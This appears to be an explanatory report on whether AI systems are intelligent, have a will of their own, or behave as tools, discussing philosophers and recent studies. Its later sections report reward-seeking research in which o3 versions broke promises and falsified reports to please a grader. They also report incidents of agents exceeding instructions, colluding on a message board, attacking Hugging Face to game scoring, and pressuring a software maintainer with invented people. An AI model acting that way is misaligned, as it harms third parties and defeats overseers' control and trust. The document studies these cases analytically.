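which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his target is a definition. If intelligence simply *is* the capacity to give sensible replies, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute this. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

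Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without working like a human brain. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology is very different from ours. Denying that they were intelligent, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". He also says that if people equipped a machine to learn and to solve problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own and not its programmers'. A neural network is much closer to the learning machine than to the one with the list.

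The philosopher Tim Maudlin nevertheless used the example against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, writing that their definition "fails immediately". This is a fair objection to the definition, but their argument treats behaviour as evidence, and evidence can be good even if it could conceivably mislead. No real model could be a look-up machine. Llama 3.1, for example, has 70 billion weights, far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) had already argued that a machine which only memorised its answers could not pass the Turing test.

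Maudlin thinks size doesn't matter. He says that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right outputs, how big it has to be is an open question, and that language models show it can be smaller than the universe. But in making this last claim, he assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show.

His other argument is better. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If someone learned that many people were making imitation apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, we can infer intelligence from a few remarks by a person because we know that a human brain produced them, but we should require more evidence from a machine built to produce humanlike text. This counts against the third premise, that the same evidence should count equally for people and machines. However, it only justifies testing machines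 harder and longer than people, not ignoring the results however hard the tests become.

New problems are especially useful for showing that a real model is not repeating somebody else's answer. A programmer had already thought of every reply Block's machine gives, but when OpenAI's model settled the Navier-Stokes problem, there was no known solution for it to repeat. Such problems cannot refute Block's argument, because his machine only has to be conceivable. Tracing a model's internal calculations, as Anthropic did with addition, can also show whether the model computed an answer or looked it up.

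### Whether the definition suits the conclusion

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they want to prove. They define intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks, but "cognitive" usually means requiring intelligence, so the definition is circular. Feser also argues that it is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can "prove" that pyrite is gold. Similarly, Feser says, a definition that a good imitation would satisfy doesn't distinguish intelligence from imitation.

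Feser also thinks they confuse intelligence with its effects. He thinks intelligence is essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, mathematics and science follow from this ability, just as water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition.

Chen and colleagues have an answer to the charge that their definition is too broad. Long before anyone knew about atoms, people could tell gold from pyrite by weighing, scratching and heating it. Each test ruled out more imitations, and "can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do" is a far more demanding test than "is yellow". The definition's circularity is harder to escape, as the dispute about bodies showed, but it matters less in practice because nearly everyone agrees that proving a theorem or planning a journey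 is a cognitive task, even without an exact definition of "cognitive".

In his main argument, which does not depend on definitions, Feser compares AI to stage magic. However convincing a trick is, we know it isn't real magic because we know the sort of methods magicians use. He says that computers process symbols by their physical form, not their meaning, and that better data or algorithms may remove their mistakes but only make the imitation more convincing.

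The comparison with a magician who only seems to saw a woman in half is weak in one respect, because a program that seems to prove a theorem may really have proved it, as a proof checker can confirm. Feser's claim that engineers design these systems to mimic intelligence fairly describes pre-training, but reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that no human has written. Feser could accept both points and still insist that only the mathematicians who read the proof know what it means.

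No test result could settle this disagreement, and Feser doesn't expect one to. He calls his claim a conceptual point about computers' methods, not a hypothesis that competes to explain the evidence. One reader asked in the comments whether there was anything computers could never do because they lack intelligence. Feser names no such task in the essay. Another reader observed that if machines could do any human job and make great discoveries unaided, the consequences would be enormous whether or not they were "really" intelligent. That is true, so an employer or a regulator can often leave Feser's question open.

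### One ability or many

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects more to Chen and colleagues' question than to their answer. It calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly deny that general intelligence is a single capacity, and they expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

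Leading researchers also disagree about whether general intelligence is a meaningful concept. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, considers it meaningless, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". Chen and colleagues mention the view that not even humans have general intelligence, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran called this the most important step in their article.

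The objection weakens their inference more than their definition. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who wins a medal for mathematics can almost certainly remember an address until the next day, so a small sample of what a person does is good evidence about the rest. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that one skill is a much poorer guide to others in AI. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the ten-part profile and zero for storing new memories. The evidence we accept for a person's general intelligence is therefore weaker evidence for a model's, even if the model's answers are just as good.

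Chen and colleagues can reply that they look at many fields rather than inferring breadth from one. They can add that a system can have a serious gap and still be generally intelligent. David Duffy made this case on Daily Nous by comparing language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that leaves them unable to keep new memories. Duffy does not think this makes them any less generally intelligent. The comparison works for memory, but probably few patients have all of GPT-5's gaps at once.

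Tests can do more to resolve this objection than any of the others. Researchers can measure each ability separately, and new models have already closed some of the gaps that GPT-5 had. Tests cannot determine how many gaps a system may have and still count as human-level, because that depends on how people choose to define "human-level".

### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In the company's demonstration, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Brockman emphasized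 its ability to operate a computer, often faster than any person. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men knew the technology well, and both had a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

Independent specialists doubted the claim, for different reasons. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, who strongly expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He was probably right, but this would count against the claim only under a definition that requires every human ability, and Chen and colleagues require almost all of them. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, made the more basic objection that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge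 the claim by, and that a high score on one test cannot show that a system has become a different kind of thing.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That is consistent with calling it human-level. He also complained that it lacks a creative spark, which would be an objection if anyone could measure it. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

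### One model and three definitions

Definitions of AGI in current use emphasise the economic value of what a system can do, how efficiently it learns, or how broad its abilities are. Each has an easier and a stricter reading, and Astra's results give different verdicts:

| Definition | Easier reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Work done on a computer: unproven | All paid work: no |
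| Efficiency of learning | Practice on the new task only: yes, for the games in ARC-AGI-3 | Training text included: no |
| Breadth of abilities | Almost all mental tasks: yes, if Chen and colleagues are right | Every human mental ability: probably not |

OpenAI's charter uses the economic definition of AGI, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much paid work is physical, and language models still often fail at simple tasks with a simulated robot. The evidence on computer work is mixed. Finishing week-long software tasks about half the time is impressive, but it is not the same as outperforming professionals, and tests have tended to overstate what models achieve in real jobs. Rebecca Johnson adds that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the labour market could therefore make a model an AGI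 or stop it from being one.

ARC Prize prefers the second kind of definition. *ARC Prize 2025*, by its founders Chollet and Knoop and their colleagues (2026), calls the ability to generalise from a few examples to new tasks "a core aspect of intelligence". Astra meets this standard in ARC-AGI-3 if only practice on the games themselves counts towards those examples, but ARC Prize did not consider this enough to call it an AGI.

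Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first, and that it would learn better than people while having read far less. Astra fails that standard because of the amount of data used to train it, however well it plays games. Chen and colleagues would not count learning efficiency, for the same reason that they do not ask how long a chess master took to learn.

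Defining AGI by breadth of ability gives the earliest date for its arrival. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time were already general because they could do tasks they had not been directly trained to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could be programmed for almost any calculation. On this view, AGI already existed before Astra, and Astra is a better version of it.

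Astra still falls short of human-level intelligence if breadth is interpreted most strictly, most likely because of its memory. Someone who uses Astra to check a contract may never notice this limitation, but someone who wants it to take over from an experienced assistant will notice within a few weeks.

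## How to judge whether an AI system has a will of its own

People who disagree about whether an AI system has a will of its own often mean different things by "will". A better memory would make Astra a better assistant, but it would not give the model desires.

### Four meanings of "will"

In the weakest sense, a system has a will if its behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it adapts to circumstances to reach the same result. A simple test is whether the system tries another way when something blocks it. A dog goes round a wall that would stop a ball rolling downhill. An AI agent also passes this test if it finds a website down and looks for the same figures elsewhere.

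A stricter test comes from animal psychology. An experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the rat dislike that food. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food, and if it carries on, pressing had become a habit. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung cites this kind of experiment as a way to distinguish pursuing an outcome from acting out of habit.

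"Will" can also mean choosing between options. Evidence for this would be that the system had more than one option and that its own aims and beliefs determined which one it took. An experimenter can test for this by changing a single belief and seeing whether the action changes.

In a stronger sense, having a will means setting one's own goals. People take up gardening or give up chess without anyone telling them to. Evidence of such a will in an AI system would be a lasting goal that it adopted for itself and could later revise or drop. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the term "free agents" for AI systems that pursue goals without a defined role or explicit instructions, and states that none exist yet.

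Finally, wanting can be conscious. A thirsty person looks for water and also feels thirst. There is no agreed test for such feelings in a machine. A language model's statement that it wants something is weak evidence of them, because the model learned to talk from the writings of people who do want things.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, and Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* explains them using a thermostat. Taking the physical stance means following the current through the circuit. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thermostat will keep the room at a set temperature because its makers built it to do that.

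The third way is to take the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. Someone who knows nothing about a mouse's nerves can still explain why it ran from a cat by saying that it saw the cat and was afraid. Similarly, AlphaZero's opponent cannot follow its calculations but can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen.

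Dennett held that anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. He imagined a Martian who could calculate the movement of every particle. The Martian might predict exactly where each member of an opera audience would sit, but would miss the pattern that people who like Handel buy tickets when the opera house puts on Handel.

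People adopt the stance too easily. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed agency even to simple geometric shapes moving on a screen. A thermostat also seems to "want" the room to be at 20 degrees and to "believe" the room is too cold.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2025) makes two changes to deal with this. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists of, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He also requires an explanation in terms of choices to be clearly better than one without them. The thermostat fails this second test because its design explains its behaviour just as well and more simply.

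### List's three conditions

List holds that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

These conditions match distinctions that courts already draw. They exclude a sleepwalker who knocks someone over but not a person who plans an attack.

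List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of how they should be, so neither has to involve feeling. Critics object that a language model may answer a question differently when it is reworded, which suggests that the model has no stable belief on the matter. List replies that accurate internal representations would help a network predict text, so training could produce them. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units in language models that track where places are and when things happened. This is good evidence of something that works like belief, but weaker evidence of anything like desire.

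Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention causally controls the action if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of her brain cells does not control the action, since she would also have raised her arm if a few of them had been in a different state.

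The same test works for software. Suppose an agent reads in its notes that a file is a duplicate and deletes it. If the agent deletes the file however this is worded, but keeps it when it reads that the file is the only copy, then something like a belief controls the action.

### How a deterministic program can have options

List argues that a deterministic program could meet the second condition, even though its present state completely fixes its next step, because "possible" means different things at different levels of description.

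Suppose an agent is trying to fix a bug and has located the fault in one file. Many detailed states of the computer fit that description, and they can lead to different actions:

detailed state A → the agent rewrites the function

detailed state B → the agent adds a check

Each detailed state allows only one outcome, but a description of the agent's aims and beliefs allows either. List argues that choices belong to this higher level of description. To explain why an agent did one thing rather than another, we have to assume that it had both options.

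One objection is that the second option seems open only because the description leaves out detail. If the computer was in state A, the agent was always going to rewrite the function. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who think free will is incompatible with determinism typically say it requires the ability to act otherwise even if all the physical facts stay the same. They would not count List's options as real.

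But their standard would also rule out free will in people if human brains are deterministic. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers said that free will is compatible with determinism. Anyone who agrees needs a reason other than determinism to deny that a program can choose. Adding randomness to the program would not show that it can choose either, because a die is unpredictable but doesn't make choices.

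A choice can be predictable. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but the order is still his choice.

### Martela's stronger claim

List explains what free will in AI would take but does not settle whether any current system has it. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, claims that agents built on language models already have it. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined an agent called Voyager and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik.

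*Voyager* (2023) describes a program that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world, gather materials and make tools. The program explores without human help and builds a library of skills that it can reuse in a new world. Nobody could predict its moves by studying GPT-4's weights, and an explanation such as "it is looking for iron to make a better pickaxe" would be far more useful, which is the kind of evidence List asks for.

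Voyager is therefore a good example of goal-directed behaviour and, on List's account, of choice, but it is a poor example of a system that sets its own ends. Its developers gave it a long-term goal, which *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) reports as "discovering as many diverse things as possible", and Voyager worked out the steps. The fictional drone is even weaker evidence, since it can illustrate a definition but cannot show that a real machine meets it.

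Martela says in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that anything meeting all three conditions must have free will. This follows only if the conditions are right, and someone who thinks free will requires choosing one's own goals would add a fourth.

Martela also distinguishes "functional" free will, the kind he attributes to these agents, from "physical" free will. List rejects the distinction because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. He holds that free will, in both people and machines, belongs only to the level at which we talk about agents and choices.

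### Acting without intelligence or intention

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that AI systems act but do not understand anything. He compares them with a sea wave, which can affect the world but, unlike a system trained by reinforcement learning, cannot learn to do so better. Floridi thinks people have never before met something that learns to act successfully without being intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, adds that AI lacks intention and genuine reasoning.

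One of Floridi's examples is that in January 2023 ChatGPT could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Such mistakes are now poor evidence about the best models. His deeper claim is that language models work on the form of text and not its meaning. Better results could not refute this claim or Feser's similar one about computers.

Floridi and List disagree less about how AI systems behave than their conclusions suggest. List points out that Floridi and Jeff Sanders accepted in 2004 that some artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. The dispute is over whether an internal state that functions as an intention really is an intention.

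van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, turns Floridi's view around. She does not accept that language models lack intelligence, but she questions whether they are agents, a word she would keep for things that matters can be "up to". The philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly argued in 2018 that people start, supervise and manage what robots do, so the two should count as collaborators.

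List replies that a system waiting for a prompt is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant rather than absent. The comparison is imperfect because a hibernating animal wakes without instructions. But Nyholm's description fits a chatbot better than it fits an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

Wong doubts that behaviour alone can show whether a system is an agent, because people see agency too readily. But looking only at how a system works risks ruling out anything unlike a human or an animal, so he wants both kinds of evidence. He thinks we would stop calling something an agent if we found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency, as with Block's machine, which looks up every reply.

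Wong grants that reinforcement learning gives some reason to say ChatGPT has goals. He doubted this partly because ChatGPT did poorly on ARC puzzles and similar tests of reasoning, but that reason is much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. His other reason, that researchers do not understand how a model's internal workings produce its abilities, is still a good one.

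Wong also describes a biological theory on which a system's goals are its own only if they help keep it going. A bacterium swimming towards food has such a goal, but an AI agent booking a flight does not, because nothing happens to the agent if the passenger misses the plane. The theory clearly explains why animals differ from today's AI, but it is hard to apply to people, who also have goals that do nothing to keep them alive, such as finishing a crossword, or that put their lives at risk, such as going on hunger strike. Its defenders could say that these goals grew out of the needs of a living body, but then whether a goal is someone's own depends partly on where it came from.

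### Aims that come from outside

People often argue that an AI system has no aims of its own because developers and users gave it all of them. The usual reply is that human aims come from outside too. Evolution gave people hunger, and their families often gave them a religion or a football team to support. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's character, nobody would have it. Dung likewise thinks an account of agency should not rule out a system because of its origin.

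This reply refutes the simple form of the argument, but not a narrower version, which holds that an aim is not a system's own if somebody else chose it on purpose and can replace it at will. Evolution doesn't choose people's aims on purpose. Parents may try to, but they can't replace their children's aims at will, and the children may grow up to reject what they were taught. However, a user can replace an AI agent's goal by typing another sentence, and a developer can retrain the underlying model.

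Employment is a closer comparison than childhood. An accountant's employer also decides which accounts she works on, but she took the job for her own reasons and can resign. Today's AI agents have nothing that clearly corresponds to those reasons.

So where an aim came from matters less than who can change it now, and whether the system itself can. Both are matters of degree. Dung's account allows for this, because he considers a system more autonomous if it can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it. He gives the example of cats, which acquire new preferences over their lives.

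The argument also assumes that AI systems acquire the aims their developers intend. In one case, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The program learned to run to the right and ignore the coin.

### An aim that developers did not intend

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's output. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When both lead to the same output, its behaviour doesn't show which one it learned.

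In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They chose pairs of programming styles that work equally well, such as single and double quotation marks.

The researchers then used a language model to write thousands of false documents, including news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies ordinary programming tasks, and compared how often each used double quotation marks:

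grader gap = rate when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points, so the model tends to side with the grader. If it sided with users, the gap would be negative.

The documents had to contrast the grader's taste with users' taste. If they had mentioned only the grader's, a model disposed to help users might have treated it as the users' taste too. The documents also never showed an AI following anyone's preference, so the model had no such behaviour to copy.

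The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that, on average across 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap between the two changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues then tried something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

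| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The late version was honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, whatever the company's leadership wanted.

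To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured. On three other tests, it wrongly showed that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The method also gave a much larger gap for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. On one style, the gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

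This is unusually direct evidence for List's third condition, because the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and its actions changed accordingly. The experiment also shows that training can produce an aim that developers did not intend, so people do not deliberately choose all of an AI system's aims.

The result does not show a system choosing its own goals. The model did not decide to care about graders, any more than people decide to like sugar, and it pursued the approval of a scoring program that people had built. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

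The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. These versions also lacked the safety training of the o3 that customers used, so the 87% does not estimate how often the finished product would break a promise.

### Dung's five dimensions of agency

Dung offers a middle course between calling these systems agents and denying it. He describes agency along five dimensions, on which a system can score high or low:

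- **Goal-directedness:** how far it seeks out certain states and keeps them up when something interferes.
- **Autonomy:** how far it can start acting without a prompt, and learns instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** how far it can affect the world without a person carrying out its suggestions.
- **Planning:** how far ahead it can pursue a goal through steps that depend on one another.
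- **Intentionality:** whether it acts for reasons, which for Dung means having beliefs and being able to examine and revise its reasons.

A system needs some goal-directedness to count as an agent. The other four can vary separately. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has very little efficacy but may score high on everything else.

The table applies List's conditions and Dung's dimensions to four systems. The chatbot is a language model without tools, and the long-running agent is a language model in a harness that lets it work on a computer for hours.

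| | Thermostat | Chess program (AlphaZero) | Chatbot | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List: intentional agency** | No: its design explains it as well | Doubtful: a simpler explanation may do | Perhaps: it aims at suitable answers, but wording can change them | Yes: it works round obstacles to finish a job |
| **List: alternative possibilities** | No: it makes no choices to explain | Doubtful: it selects moves, perhaps only by calculation | Perhaps: it can answer in several ways | Yes: it selects among methods |
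| **List: causal control** | No: the switch explains what it does | Doubtful: its search may explain its moves | Perhaps: some beliefs may control answers | Probably: new information changes its actions |
| **Dung: goal-directedness** | Minimal: it restores one temperature | Clear but narrow: it tries to win | Some: it keeps to the task in a conversation | High: it pursues one result by many routes |
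| **Dung: autonomy** | Low: it runs unprompted but learns nothing | Mixed: it taught itself, but someone starts each game | Low: it waits for each message | Medium: it needs one instruction, then continues |
| **Dung: efficacy** | Some: it heats a real room | Low: it affects only a game | None: people must act on its text | Medium: it acts directly, but mostly on computers |
| **Dung: planning** | None | High but narrow: it looks many moves ahead | Limited: it seldom works beyond the next reply | High: some can finish week-long software tasks |
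| **Dung: intentionality** | None | None: it cannot examine its reasons | Unclear: the reasons it gives may not be the real ones | Unclear: it revises plans, but has the same problem |

AlphaZero is the hardest system to classify. List denies free will to a chess computer because a rule linking each position to the next move explains its play without mentioning choice. This argument works well for a simple program, but AlphaZero's rule is a large network that nobody can follow in detail, and the easiest way to explain a move is to say that it helps AlphaZero win. List notes that if the rule has to mention the program's objective, the explanation may still involve choice.

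The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on efficacy and lower on goal-directedness, so neither has more agency overall. Dung allows an overall ranking only when one system scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The long-running agent has more agency than the chatbot in this sense, even if both use the same model, because the harness lets it keep working and act directly.

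### What "no will of its own" can still mean

The claim that an AI system has no will of its own is false of today's agents if it means that they do not pursue goals. If it means that they cannot choose, its truth depends on what choice requires. Someone who thinks that choosing requires being able to choose differently with every physical fact unchanged can deny that AI agents choose, but would have to say the same of people if human brains are deterministic.

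The claim that AI has no will of its own is most accurate when it means that AI systems do not choose their own goals. People still give agents their main goals, as Chai and Railton observed. But training can add an aim that nobody requested, such as seeking reward. Agents have also exceeded their instructions in real use, though going too far in pursuit of an assigned goal is different from adopting another one. An agent that took up a lasting project unasked, and kept or dropped it for its own reasons, would be much stronger evidence of a will in this sense.

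Whether any AI system consciously wants anything remains open. A system could meet List's and Dung's definitions without feeling anything, so a high score in the table is not evidence of feeling. AI systems may well have no conscious wants, but no experiment described here could confirm that.

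## How to judge whether an AI system is behaving as a tool

People can investigate whether an AI system behaves as a tool without first settling whether it wants anything. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the best-known writer to deny that AI is a tool, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that it is an agent because it makes decisions and comes up with ideas on its own. He contrasted it with Gutenberg's press, which printed the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. He made the same argument at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

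Harari made an earlier version of the claim on American television. Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, replied in *AI is not an agent*, calling the claim a serious and increasingly common mistake.

### The tool view at its strongest

In Margaryan's account, a person uses AI to act on something to reach an outcome. The person's goals drive the whole process, so the agency belongs to the person. She says that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and that machines cannot currently do these things. She also rejects the popular compromise that people and AI "collaborate", because collaborators need a similar status, which includes being able to bear moral responsibility.

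Harari's two reasons do not refute this view. AlphaZero has created new chess moves, but Lovelace already expected a machine to work out formulas that nobody had solved. It is also not unusual for a device to make decisions by itself. An autopilot constantly decides how far to move an aircraft's controls, and pilots still regard it as an instrument.

The tool view also draws attention to the people who trained the model, chose its task and switched it on. Harari's way of talking can hide them. Margaryan cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's point that when people seem to hand agency to machines, they really hand it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

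Still, the view that an AI system is a tool has to rule out some behaviour. If the system would count as a tool whatever it did, calling it one wouldn't help a user decide whether to leave it running overnight.

### Four tests

Margaryan's description implies four tests of whether a system is behaving as a tool:

1. It stays within what its user asked for.
2. Its user can foresee roughly what it will do.
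3. It serves no aim but the user's.
4. Its effects trace back to somebody's decision.

Ordinary tools would fail the strictest versions of these criteria. A chainsaw sometimes kicks back, and a car whose brakes fail keeps moving when the driver tries to stop it. The car is still a tool, though a broken one, because it doesn't look for a way around obstacles as a goal-directed system would. Going beyond instructions therefore counts against the tool view mainly when the system adapts to obstacles.

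The fourth test has the opposite problem, because a loose version is too easy to pass. Everything an AI system does traces back to somebody's decision to switch it on. Everything an employee does likewise traces back to the decision to hire her, but an employer who hires an embezzler has not decided to embezzle. The test is useful only if passing it requires that somebody decided on roughly the kind of action the system took.

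All four tests apply to a system in use, not to a model on its own. The same model may pass them in one harness and fail them in another.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It gave each agent a program to attack and told it to use one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but failed to do either.

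OpenAI let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

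The trouble began with 198 of the 898 tasks, which no model had ever solved and which probably had no solution. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for another way to get a passing score, and many looked to Hugging Face's systems for information about how the scoring worked. They were trying to fool a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using.

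The agents clearly failed the first test, because their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program. Many recognised this limit in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope and then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages make it hard to argue that the agents had missed the instruction, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches a decision, as Claude's false account of how it does addition showed.

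The agents also adapted, which a car with failed brakes does not do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI found an earlier message board and deleted it when rebuilding the system, and that later agents set up a new one by a different method.

The result on foresight is mixed, because OpenAI did not expect the attack but had warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's systems, which the company took offline, and tests resumed on 7 July. Anyone who had put all this together could have predicted more misbehaviour, but could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another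 company.

The third test is the hardest to apply. OpenAI (2026), in its first account of the incident, described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". That could describe a very obedient tool, but the agents pursued the score at the expense of its purpose. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit the flaws, and a faked pass would have made the measurement worthless.

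The agents also worked for one another. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scoring program or information about it, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help other agents, with some agents counted under more than one motive. Some agents risked their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, although some of them already thought they were unlikely to pass. No user had asked for any of this. OpenAI believes the agents learned to do this in training in which models worked in teams, using a tool the company had provided for that purpose.

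As for the fourth test, people decided to run the evaluation and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, but nobody decided that the agents should attack Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Most of OpenAI's agents did not do this. The company had launched tens of thousands of them, and only 1,200 were on the message board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

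These counts are rough. The records were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of them, though the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found mistakes in its work and worried that its interpretations of the agents' behaviour were too charitable. The account of the main events does not depend on its reading, since OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated them separately.

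### The UK institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month while testing whether seven models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer or another human reviewer caught and rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

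Unlike OpenAI, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. It had not told them to leave real people alone, so whether they went beyond what it asked depends on whether unstated limits count. They would count for a person, since someone who hires a locksmith to open a door doesn't have to tell him not to burgle the neighbours. With an ordinary tool, the user has to set every limit. AISI explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave acceptably, needed to be told such limits. It was therefore already relying on its agents in a way that nobody relies on an ordinary tool.

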